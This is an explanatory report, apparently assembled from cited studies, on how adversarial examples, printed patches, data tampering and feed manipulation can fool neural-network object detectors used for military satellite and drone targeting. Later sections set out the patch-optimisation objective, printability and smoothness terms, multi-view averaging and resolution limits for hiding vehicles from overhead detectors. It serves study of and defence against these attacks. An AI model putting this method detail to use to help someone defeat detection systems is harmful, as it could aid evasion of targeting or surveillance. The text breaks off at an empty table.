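# Security of AI vision systems in defence and aerospace against deliberate attack

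## How defence and aerospace missions use machine vision

Machine vision is the use of software to interpret images. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to find vehicles, ships and aircraft in pictures from satellites and drones. Some weapons use it to steer towards a target, and some spacecraft use it to work out their position relative to another object. Most of these systems now run on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Researchers have closely studied a weakness in these networks since 2013. A person who alters the scene or the image in the right way can make the network miss an object, mislabel it or detect something that is not there. The harm depends on where the network's output goes and whether anyone checks it.

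### From scene to decision

When a satellite or drone photographs a truck parked beside a road, its camera records the reflected sunlight as a grid of pixels. A radio link carries the image to a ground station, where a neural network called a detector draws boxes around objects and labels them. The detector gives each box a confidence score, such as 0.83 for "truck", and software discards every box that scores below a threshold the operators have chosen. The remaining boxes go to an analyst's screen or, on some drones, to the guidance system. Later steps do not restore what an earlier step has lost, so if the threshold is 0.50, a truck that scores 0.49 never reaches the analyst or the guidance system.

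The best-documented chain of this kind is the American Maven Smart System, a map-based targeting platform that Palantir builds. It is now the best-known product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. Detectors find possible targets in live satellite or drone feeds, and each appears on the screen in a yellow box. The user can select one, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the interface.

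### What the sensors record

Electro-optical imagery, made from visible or near-visible light, looks like ordinary photography and needs daylight and a clear view. Thermal infrared cameras detect the heat that objects give off, so a truck with a warm engine stands out at night, though thick cloud still blocks their view. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works by day or night and through cloud. The sensor sends out pulses as it moves and records the echoes, and a processor combines echoes from many points along the path as if one very long antenna had collected them. An object's colour does not affect the resulting image, in which metal corners look bright, calm water looks black, and a grainy speckle covers everything.

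Buyers increasingly mix these sources. Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, uses its own satellites and other firms' electro-optical and SAR satellites to flag changes on the ground for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*.

The detail available to a detector depends on ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down, this equals the camera's height multiplied by the width of one sensor element and divided by the focal length. A satellite at 500 kilometres with 5-micrometre elements and an 8-metre focal length gets about 31 centimetres per pixel. A drone at 100 metres with 3-micrometre elements and a 10-millimetre lens gets 3 centimetres. A truck 9 metres long and 2.5 metres wide therefore covers roughly 29 by 8 pixels in the satellite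 image and 300 by 83 in the drone's. Anything an adversary paints on the truck has to remain visible at the image's resolution to affect the detector, and most detail finer than about 30 centimetres blurs away in the satellite image.

### How engineers train and score a detector

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that engineers train the algorithm on a very large set of labelled images, from which it learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. The network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each training image, software compares the boxes the network drew with those drawn by human labellers, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the weights capture whatever regularities in the images predicted the labels. Nobody chooses these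 regularities, and they may differ from the ones a person would use.

Labelling images is a large part of the cost. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the imagery. NGA now has a labelling contract worth $700 million. It also runs a shared library where developers can train models on 1.4 million licensed images, according to NGA (2025).

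A detector's performance at a given threshold is measured by precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. A box usually counts as correct if it overlaps the true outline by an agreed amount, often half of the area the two cover together. If a test set contains 100 trucks and the detector returns 90 boxes, of which 72 are correct, precision is 80 per cent and recall is 72 per cent. At a lower threshold, the detector might return 150 boxes with 90 correct, which raises recall to 90 per cent but reduces precision to 60 per cent. Project Maven had poor precision at first, with more than half of its early detections wrong, according to Lawfare.

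Mean average precision, or mAP, summarises this trade-off as a single figure from 0 to 100 per cent. Testers sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall for each class of object, and average the areas under the curves. Researchers like mAP because it does not depend on the choice of one threshold. A fielded system, however, runs at one threshold, so if an attack cuts mAP from 80 to 60, the share of trucks the detector misses could be much higher or lower than a fifth.

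### Current uses

Intelligence agencies run detectors over satellite imagery to decide where their analysts should look. When an analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) downloads an image, computer vision runs on it first, according to a senior official in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson, the agency's former director for analysis, regards change detection and persistent monitoring as proven. Change detection flags departures from a known baseline, and persistent monitoring follows objects such as vessels and launchers over time. Companies sell both as services. Maxar won an NGA order to count and classify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites at once (Maxar, 2025), and Taylor (2025) reports in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA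 by Maxar* that results arrive within hours of collection. Detections arrived even faster when the US Army flew a camera on a high-altitude balloon, reaching the operator in under three minutes for vessels, vehicles and aircraft, according to ISS Tracker's *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view*.

Detectors on attack drones play a much more direct part in the strike. A source close to the manufacturer told Janes (2026) that Ukraine has received tens of thousands of Bumblebee quadcopters, on which AI identifies targets and the operator chooses among them. Ukraine also used more than 10,000 of the longer-range Hornet drones in three months, according to Rozouvan (2026). The Hornet reportedly lets an operator select a flagged object and leave the final approach to the drone.

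Jamming is a major reason for using machine vision in drones. Ukraine's defence ministry, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), says AI helps drones navigate where GPS is unreliable and identify targets in the last phase of flight. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says the operator usually guides the drone to the right area, and the drone searches for the target alone if the link then fails. The same expert expects operators to remain necessary, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres unsupervised could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) describes a more autonomous Swedish drone that chose its own target and bombed it, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. In such a design,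 people exercise much of their judgement when they draw the map, before the drone has seen anything.

Vision on board spacecraft is less mature. Some satellites screen out cloudy frames before transmission, and cameras help some spacecraft to dock. Pierson wants to go much further and put detectors in orbit, which would find objects sooner, send less data down and keep working when an enemy cuts communications. Speed is a strong argument for this, but security suffers if a satellite transmits only boxes and labels, because the analyst on the ground has no picture to check them against. For drone imagery, NGA has fielded a kit that runs detectors near the front and sends the results to soldiers' handheld devices. The agency's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that units can train a new model for it in hours or days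 instead of months.

### Where a person checks the output

CSIS says analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, and judges that the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting without loss of rigour. The volume of data makes this hard to accept without evidence. In 2022 Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of the company's imagery, so keeping pace with that one company would take about 31,000 analysts. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day at NGA. At ten seconds each, reviewing one million detections would fill nearly 350 eight-hour shifts, and according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the data could triple within five to ten years.

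Whitworth added that Army leaders want units to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of twenty people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in exercises, split that work, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In the war with Iran, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites former officials who think the systems largely performed as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That rate left little time for a second look, but it does not by itself prove that review was hasty, because planners may have vetted many of the targets long before the war.

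Reviewers mostly see what the detector has found, which is a security weakness. They can reject a false alarm, but the detector draws no box around a truck it misses, and if the software also selects which images people review, nobody may open that image. Manual work currently reduces this risk. Pierson complains that American analysts still scan much imagery by hand, partly because there is little doctrine on how to use a confidence score, and recommends making machine-first detection the default. That would save a lot of labour but remove most of the chances of spotting a hidden truck by accident.

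Review can also fail when the detection is correct. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven flagged a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a box and a label cannot show who is inside or where they are going.

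### Why small changes mislead a network

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the underlying weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a network classified correctly and computed changes, too faint for a person to notice, that made it mislabel them. For example, it labelled an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The same images often fooled other networks, an effect called transfer. This matters to the military reader because transfer lets an attacker with no access to the target model approximate an attack made with full knowledge of it, as Alhajjar (2022) points out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

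Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation a year later, and a toy model is enough to follow it. Let an image have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants a lower score darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. No pixel moves by more than three levels on a standard 256-level greyscale.

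If the model converts its score to a confidence with the standard logistic function, a score of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.62. Lowering the score by 1.0, to −0.5, reduces the confidence to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.50, the model then no longer reports the truck.

Random noise typically shifts a detector's output by only about 0.01, a hundred times less than a deliberate attack pattern of the same strength, because the effects of the random pixel changes mostly cancel out. A detector can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail against an attack pattern no stronger than the camera's noise.

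Real networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over small changes. An attacker who has the model can calculate how the score responds to each pixel, adjust the image accordingly and repeat. The changes can also be easy to see. In the toy model, moving 200 pixels (2 per cent of the image) by 0.5 each, from mid-grey to black or white, also shifts the score by 1.0. A conspicuous pattern printed on a vehicle's roof works in the same way.

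### Snow, haze and unfamiliar ground

Detectors also fail when nobody is attacking them. Maven's early models were trained on drone footage of the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the backgrounds were green and the objects different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine the models could not recognise tanks, distinguish a tank that had lost its turret, or pick out objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent and rose again only after the team had collected new satellite images and the vendors had retrained the models. Falls of this size are serious however accuracy is measured, but the figures cannot be compared with mAP scores because Manson did not say how the team defined accuracy. At sea, spray on a boat's only camera can break its tracking.

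Haze washes out contrast and snow changes the background, producing images unlike the data the model learned from. Engineers call such inputs out of distribution. More varied training data is a reasonable remedy for weather, which does not change in response to retraining. An adversary adapts to the retrained model and can search for the rare change that causes the most errors, so a good average score on ordinary test images is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

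Natural interference and deliberate attack are harder to tell apart in the field. Russian crews who paint stripes on their trucks are exploiting the same weakness that snow exposes in Ukraine, very possibly without having computed the pattern. When detections drop along a stretch of road, an analyst cannot tell from the bounding boxes alone whether the cause is haze, paint or an absence of trucks.

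## What attackers want, know and can reach

A threat model is a security engineer's statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Stripes painted on a Russian truck, for example, may be a serious attack on Ukrainian detectors or useless, depending on what the crew wanted and how much they knew about the detectors' software. Researchers have often been careless about threat models. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked anyone who studies an attack for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of where it would matter. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) complained that most academic work still ignored attacks that someone could carry out physically.

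### Goals

To hide a truck, an attacker only has to push the detector's confidence score for it below the threshold, without making the detector mistake it for something else. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) adopts this goal and does not try to change the label.

Attackers may try to have an object mislabelled when it is too conspicuous to hide. Some need only a wrong label of any kind, as in *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar recognition. Others need a specific wrong label, such as "bus" for a missile launcher, which is usually harder to achieve.

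False targets make the detector draw boxes where there is nothing of interest. A few can draw fire or attention away from the real object, and a large number can overwhelm the analysts. In a RAND Corporation study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) point out that such flooding works only until the defenders stop relying on the software, and that each false box also gives the defenders a training example. The study then analyses only attacks that hide real objects, so its generally reassuring conclusions do not extend to false targets.

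An attacker may also want the defenders to stop relying on the software. Armed forces that have built their targeting around machine speed would lose much of that speed if commanders no longer trusted the software's detections. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this goal as eroding a model's integrity. The victim wastes money on repairs and goes back to doing the work by hand.

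An attacker can pursue any of these goals across all of a model's outputs or only some of them. F-Secure's *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems* (2021) gives the example of a model that counts cars in satellite pictures of car parks. A rival might want to spoil all its counts or only those for one retailer, though spoiling them all is easier to notice. *AutoDetect* (2025), on tampering with military detectors, similarly notes that thorough testing before deployment would reveal a model that fails completely on one class of object.

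*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts goals more coarsely. It distinguishes attacks on integrity, availability and privacy, and has no category for lost trust. Hiding, mislabelling and inventing objects all violate integrity, because the model gives wrong answers that suit the attacker. Flooding comes closer to an attack on availability, which denies users timely and reliable service. Privacy attacks steal the model or its training data, and they matter here mainly because a stolen model makes the other attacks easier.

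A capable enemy would probably pursue several goals together. Chinese military writers recommend striking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time, according to Defense One (2025). They suggest methods including coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another, and electromagnetic noise that ties up scarce computers. These proposals provide evidence of intent, but little evidence about whether the methods work.

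### Knowledge

A white-box attacker has an exact copy of the target model, including its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and all its weights. A black-box attacker has no such copy, and NIST calls everything in between grey-box. In NIST's usage, a black-box attacker can normally send images to the model and read its outputs, and recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries. But hardly any enemy can query a targeting system, so a military attacker would more often have to train a stand-in model, compute the attack on that and hope it also works on the target.

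Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network to sort pictures into ten classes, and it labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then simulated five attackers with different knowledge. The best-informed attacker computed altered pictures directly on the target network. The other four each trained a substitute network using only what they were assumed to know, computed altered pictures on it, and tried them on the target.

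| What the attacker had | Target's accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| The exact model, with its weights | 8% |
| The architecture and the training data | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would score 10 per cent, so even the attacker who knew nothing left the network little better than guessing. That attacker's lack of knowledge reduced the attack's effect by only 10 points out of a possible 65. Knowing the architecture alone added 3 points to the effect, knowing the training data alone added 2, and knowing both added 8.

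Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon should give priority to protecting its weights and training data. The scores support this only weakly. Knowing the architecture helped the attacker slightly more than knowing the data did, and gaps of one or two points might disappear if the networks were retrained from a different random start. The researchers concede in a note that disclosure gave the attacker a minor advantage, which defenders should weigh against the drawbacks of secrecy. A better argument for secrecy is that an attacker without the data has to collect and label a substitute, which takes time and money even if the finished attack is nearly as good.

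These percentages are not a reliable guide to how a military detector would perform under attack. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 images of everyday things such as cars, dogs and ships, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The network gave each picture one label and drew no boxes around objects. The attackers could change every pixel digitally, and they used one simple method, much like the attack on the toy model above. RAND describes the network as having 64 hidden layers in the main text but three layers in a note, so it is hard to tell how wrong the attackers' guesses about its architecture were.

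The black-box result probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that any stand-in model trained on them ends up close to the target model. When they blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent. Blurring is a mild change, and a stand-in trained on commercial satellite images could differ much more from a target trained on classified ones.

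Attackers seldom start with no knowledge of the target model. MITRE notes that organisations often train an open-source architecture on their own data, and that their employees' publications may reveal which one. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of hiding cars from aerial detectors, regards an attacker who starts from a downloadable pretrained model as the most practical kind. It also assumes, for simplicity, that this attacker's training data match the defender's, which favours the attacker.

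Attackers can sometimes get hold of the model itself. In *FlyTrap* (2025), which deals with consumer drones that follow a person, the attacker buys the same drone and reverse-engineers it. An enemy who recovers a fairly intact military drone may be able to do the same, unless the maker has encrypted the weights well. Drones that carry their detectors on board are therefore more exposed to white-box attack than software in a guarded data centre.

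An attacker who knows the model may still be unable to predict its input. *SAIPAS* assumes that the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications but not its viewing angle, whereas earlier work assumed that the attacker knew both. *ARMOR* runs separate tests for attackers who know which defences protect the model and attackers who do not. Published success rates often come from white-box tests, so they are a rough upper limit on what an attacker could achieve with that method.

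### Access

Bastian manages SABER, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tests military AI by attacking it. His briefing marks eight points between the sensor and the finished detection where an attacker could interfere.

An attacker can place an adversarial patch, or the trigger for a hidden backdoor, in the open where the camera will see it, or arrange the scene to mislead a model that will later train on pictures of it. An army on its own territory may need little more than paint and cloth for either. Interfering with the sensor directly, for example by shining a laser into a camera, requires equipment within range.

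The remaining points of attack require access to the system. An intruder could corrupt the feed from the sensor to storage, alter training images in the database, tamper with the model or degrade the live feed the finished model uses. Someone able to query the model could use its answers to work out how it behaves or to reconstruct its training data.

Access to the video can make up for not knowing the model. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026), the attacker controls a small computer near the camera and changes the video before the victim's detector receives it. The attacker's own detector finds the object in each frame, and the software alters only that region. Erasing a truck this way should fool almost any detector, and perhaps a person. Someone painting the truck's roof has no such control over the image and needs to know much more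 about the model.

NIST's taxonomy blurs the distinction between altering a physical scene and tampering with the video of it. One of the six attacker capabilities it lists, control of the data a model receives in use, covers both painting a roof to fool the model and hijacking its video feed. These attacks have little in common for a military planner, because only the second requires breaking into a system. *ATLAS* is more useful here because it has a separate entry for access to the physical environment.

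NIST includes control of source code, which has no number of its own on Bastian's map. F-Secure describes one way to gain this control. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as a company's internal one but with a higher version number, and the company's build system downloads it by mistake. In February 2021, security researchers showed that at least 35 large technology companies were vulnerable to this.

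How much of this has happened outside the laboratory depends on which systems one counts. Bastian's March 2025 briefing stated that nobody had demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in practice in operational settings. In the same month, NIST wrote that people had demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions. The statements are compatible because NIST's prominent examples are civilian, such as face recognition and the detection of fraudulent web pages. MITRE's *ATLAS* draws on observed attacks and red-team demonstrations, and labels each technique by maturity. Altering an input by hand has the top label, "realized". Computing an alteration with full access to the model is only "demonstrated", and flooding analysts with false detections is "feasible".

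### Cheaper ways to the same result

A computed attack matters only if no simpler method works as well, and many do not meet this condition. NIST's taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods that dominate the academic literature. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

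RAND compared a sophisticated computed attack with simpler changes to sound recordings. Software that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on clean clips. The computed attack reduced this to 70 per cent, adding static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 per cent reduced accuracy significantly, and listeners could not hear the change.

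The comparison was not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues had computed their attack against a model that transcribes speech and then tried it on one that identifies speakers. They also found that the crude methods left clear statistical traces, whereas the computed attack was much harder to tell from clean audio. To be as useful to an attacker, a crude method therefore has to go unnoticed for as long as the computed one, as well as do as much initial damage, because defenders who discover an attack can retrain against that example, often with little effort.

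Ordinary concealment is a cheap alternative to an adversarial patch for defeating image-based detection. A tarpaulin hides a vehicle's shape from both the detector and the analyst, while a patch deceives only the detector and may look very odd to a person. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that a radar attacker whose transmitter can plant false echoes can fool people too, and so has no reason to settle for noise that fools only software. A patch is worth considering when covering the object is impractical, as with an aircraft that must be ready to take off, or when the cover would itself attract attention.

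### What an intruder would do

Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks through the network for a related reason. An enemy would have to break into the network to change pixels on their way to the detector, and could then launch a more destructive attack from there. They therefore assume an enemy who can change only physical objects and transmitted signals, although many of their experiments insert the changes digitally to test the best case for the attacker.

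Destroying a system gives the intruder away. If a server goes down, its owners notice, restore a backup and have people analyse the images in the meantime. If the server keeps running but falsely reports an empty airfield, they may base their plans on that report for weeks. *ATLAS* allows for this kind of attack, in which a process seems normal although someone has altered it. The RAND report accepts that an intruder could subtly manipulate data while staying inside the network. Its comparison with radar in the Second World War, where the advantage went to whichever side noticed and answered a countermeasure faster, also suggests that an unnoticed deception is very valuable.

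F-Secure shows how an attacker can deceive a model by changing less than 2 per cent of a picture. In its example, software shrinks a photograph of a car park from 2,048 by 1,294 pixels to 256 by 162 before passing it to the model. A crude shrinking method might keep one pixel from each 8 by 8 block and ignore the other 63. An attacker who changes only the pixels that are kept can make a full car park look half empty in the shrunken picture. A person looking at the full-size picture still sees a full car park, with a faint grid of grey dots over it. The attacker has to know the final size and the shrinking method but doesn't need a copy of the model.

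Even so, the reply makes a better case for worrying about intruders than about adversarial examples. Someone inside the network could delete the box from the detector's output, or substitute last week's image for today's, without knowing anything about neural networks. Altering pixels is more useful to the attacker mainly when defenders check the output, because running the detector again on the stored image would expose a deleted box but repeat an error caused by altered pixels. RAND is right that the break-in is the hard part. That makes digital alteration a problem for network security, but it is no reason to think the risk is small.

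### A parked aircraft and a moving truck

Two hiding problems show how one part of a threat model can help an attacker while another hinders them. In the first, an air force wants to hide a parked fighter, 15 metres long with a 10-metre wingspan, from a satellite detector working at 31 centimetres per pixel. In the second, a crew wants to hide a 9-metre truck from a drone flying at 100 metres, which records 30 frames a second at 3 centimetres per pixel.

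| | Parked aircraft, satellite | Moving truck, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the image | About 48 by 32 pixels | About 300 by 83 pixels |
| Likely knowledge of the model | Black-box, as the model sits in a foreign data centre | Possibly white-box, from a captured drone |
| Testing the pattern beforehand | Only on a stand-in | On the real model |
| Viewing angle | Roughly predictable from the orbit | Changes constantly |
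| Images to defeat | A few a day | 30 a second |
| Cheaper alternative | Hangar or cover | Trees, netting or smoke |

The aircraft's owner can more easily spoil a satellite image, because the target stays still, the satellite passes at known times, and the surrounding ground has room for patterns. Zhang and colleagues think that a patch at long range would have to be at least as large as a football field, which is feasible only for a fairly stationary target. However, they extrapolate from a drone camera, and a satellite's telescope magnifies far more, so a smaller patch might work. At 31 centimetres per pixel, a sheet 10 metres square fills 32 by 32 pixels, the size of an entire CIFAR-10 image.

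Staying hidden over time is harder. If a pattern works on 90 per cent of images and the satellite takes two a day, the chance of staying hidden for a week is 0.9 to the power of 14, or 23 per cent, assuming each image is independent. At 99 per cent, it rises to 87 per cent. The aircraft's owner would not know which figure applied, because the other side does not disclose what its detector missed. Fooling the software can also draw attention to the aircraft. If the software counts seven aircraft where analysts expect eight, someone may open the image and see a fighter surrounded by strange shapes. Parking the aircraft in a hangar, if one is available, avoids these problems.

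Even if the truck's crew knew far more about the drone's vision system, they could still fail to hide the truck. RAND estimates that if a pattern hid the truck in 99 per cent of frames, the drone would still detect it once every 3.3 seconds. At 60 kilometres an hour the truck covers about 56 metres in that time, and on an open road tracking software could probably link the detections into a path. To cut detections to one every ten minutes, the pattern would have to fail on no more than one frame in 18,000.

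This arithmetic treats each frame as independent, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Successive frames look nearly the same, so detections would tend to come in runs. All 18 detections in a minute might fall within 0.6 seconds, leaving the truck hidden for the rest of that minute, although 18 in a row would give the tracker a very clear fix. The constantly changing view also makes the attacker's task harder. In RAND's outdoor trial with a Jeep, the effect of the patches depended heavily on the drone's altitude, even though the researchers had full knowledge of the models.

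The truck's crew does have one advantage, which is that an attacker can verify an attack once on a copy of a model and then use it against many devices that run the same one, as MITRE points out. If a pattern worked on a captured drone, every drone with that software would share the weakness until its maker replaced the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install, but the time needed to notice the attack depends partly on luck.

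## How printed patterns hide vehicles from overhead detectors

An adversarial patch begins as a grid of random colours. Software pastes the grid onto vehicles in a large set of overhead pictures, runs a detector on them and calculates how each coloured cell affects the detections. It then shifts every colour slightly to weaken the detections, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. This closely resembles training the detector, except that the detector's weights stay fixed and the patch changes.

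### What the software minimises

Jung Heum Woo and Eun-Kyu Lee use a typical formula in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. The software looks for the patch P that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(P) = highest object score + a × unprintability(P) + b × roughness(P)

The object score is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a candidate box is to contain an object of any kind. YOLOv3, the detector Woo and Lee attacked, multiplies this score by the label's score to get the confidence score, so a low object score removes the box whatever the label.

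The formula uses the highest score because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each vehicle. Suppose three boxes on one car have scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.45, and the threshold is 0.50. Lowering the third score does not help because it is already below the threshold, and lowering only the first leaves the second above it. The software therefore lowers whichever score is currently highest until all three are below the threshold. *ARMOR* notes that printable patches are harder to make for detectors than for classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, and the overlapping boxes are probably one reason.

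The unprintability term measures how far each colour in the patch lies from the nearest colour a printer can produce. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) found in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* that without such a limit, the software drifts towards fully saturated colours. Ink cannot reproduce many of these, so the printed pattern would differ from the one the software tested.

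The roughness term, known as total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring cells, so the software favours smooth blotches over speckle. The numbers a and b set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for a pattern that prints well.

Smoothing helped the attack even in computer tests, where nothing had to be printed. With no roughness penalty, Woo and Lee's patch cut the object score by an average of 33 per cent. A moderate penalty raised this to 81 per cent, and a very heavy one, which left the patch almost a single colour, lowered it to 47 per cent. A penalty cannot improve the best possible patch, but it probably helped the optimisation find a better one than it otherwise would. The most likely reason is that the software shrinks the patch to fit a small car in a small picture, which destroys fine speckle, so any effort spent on speckle is wasted.

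### Optimising over many views

A pattern computed for one photograph usually fails on the next because the vehicle has turned, the camera has moved or the light has changed. Attackers therefore minimise the detector's average score over many simulated views. At each step, the software picks a picture at random, rotates and rescales the patch, changes the brightness and contrast, and then runs the detector. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, credit Athalye and colleagues with formalising this idea as Expectation over Transformation.

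Averaging across views forces compromises between them. Suppose darkening one cell lowers the score by 0.03 from directly overhead but raises it by 0.02 from the side. If both views are equally common, the score falls by 0.005 on average, so the software darkens the cell and the side view gets slightly worse. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) identifies such conflicts between angles as one of two main obstacles. The other is distance, since a faraway view samples only a few points of the pattern and provides little information about the rest.

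Making one pattern work on every vehicle can make it much less effective. In a simulated test by Shrestha and colleagues, a single printable pattern of this kind succeeded in 10 of 24 frames, while patterns computed separately for each frame succeeded in all 24. Pictures of vehicles disappearing from a model's output may therefore show patterns that work on only one photograph.

More simulated variety does not always help, though the evidence is mixed. Woo and Lee added simulated snow, rain and fog to the training views and concluded that weather did not improve the patches. The patches trained without weather did better in all six comparisons on their preferred measure, the average percentage fall in object score, but those trained with weather did better in all six on mAP.

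The average fall in detection score and mAP can disagree because a detector applies a threshold. If a patch cuts the scores of four cars out of five from 0.9 to zero and leaves the fifth unchanged, the average fall is 80 per cent and the detector still finds one car. If it cuts all five from 0.9 to 0.4, the average fall is only 56 per cent, but a detector with a threshold of 0.50 finds none. mAP is the more relevant measure for an attacker who wants to hide vehicles, so simulated weather may well be worth including.

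### Why altitude matters

A camera pixel records the average colour of the patch of ground it covers. If black and white cells alternate inside one pixel, the pixel comes out grey and the detector never receives the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues express the problem as a ratio:

cells per pixel = (cells across the patch × ground sample distance) ÷ width of the patch

In one example, a pattern 256 cells across fills a panel 2 metres wide, in an image with a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres. Each pixel spans 256 × 0.056 ÷ 2, or about 7.2, cells in each direction, so it averages about 51 cells. The panel is about 36 pixels wide in the image.

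At 30 centimetres per pixel, close to the sharpest commercial satellite images, the ratio of pixel width to cell width rises to 38.4, so each pixel averages nearly 1,500 cells. The whole panel is less than 7 pixels wide, and the detector receives about 44 pixels from the 65,536 cells the attacker designed.

In the toy model from the first section, altering 200 pixels hid the truck. Altering only 44 pixels by the same amount leaves the confidence at 0.57, so the detector still reports it. This comparison slightly understates the attack's effectiveness, because the truck also has fewer pixels in a coarser image. Even so, for a given camera, the number of pixels covering a pattern falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the altitude doubles the ground sample distance and leaves the patch a quarter as many pixels. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, success fell from 69 per cent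 at 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

An attacker can allow for limited image resolution by building the pattern from blocks about as wide as the ground area covered by one pixel. At 12.5 centimetres per pixel, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found that using blocks about 15 centimetres wide reduced the pattern's success rate only from 96 to 95 per cent. Such blocks are also much easier to apply to a vehicle than fine print. But at 30 centimetres per pixel, the blocks would have to be about twice as wide, and only six or seven would fit across a 2-metre panel. The remaining option is a larger pattern, which often has to extend beyond the vehicle.

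### On the vehicle, around it or all over it

A patch on the roof moves with the vehicle and usually stays in view. *ARMOR* argues that obstructions and changes of camera angle affect overhead patches less than ground-level ones, which makes digital attacks easier to reproduce in the real world. This argument is reasonable for a camera pointing straight down, but at 60 degrees from the vertical, a flat roof appears half as deep, so the patch loses half its pixels and the vehicle's unpatterned sides come into view.

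Patterns on the ground can be larger than patterns on the vehicle itself. They work because a detector also uses an object's surroundings, such as road texture and shadow, to identify it. However, the vehicle has to stay exactly where the attacker laid the pattern.

Woo and Lee compared the placements digitally, on pictures of a side street. They also pasted in random colours as a control, which shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture.

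| Placement | mAP, random colours | mAP, computed pattern | Fall in object score, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
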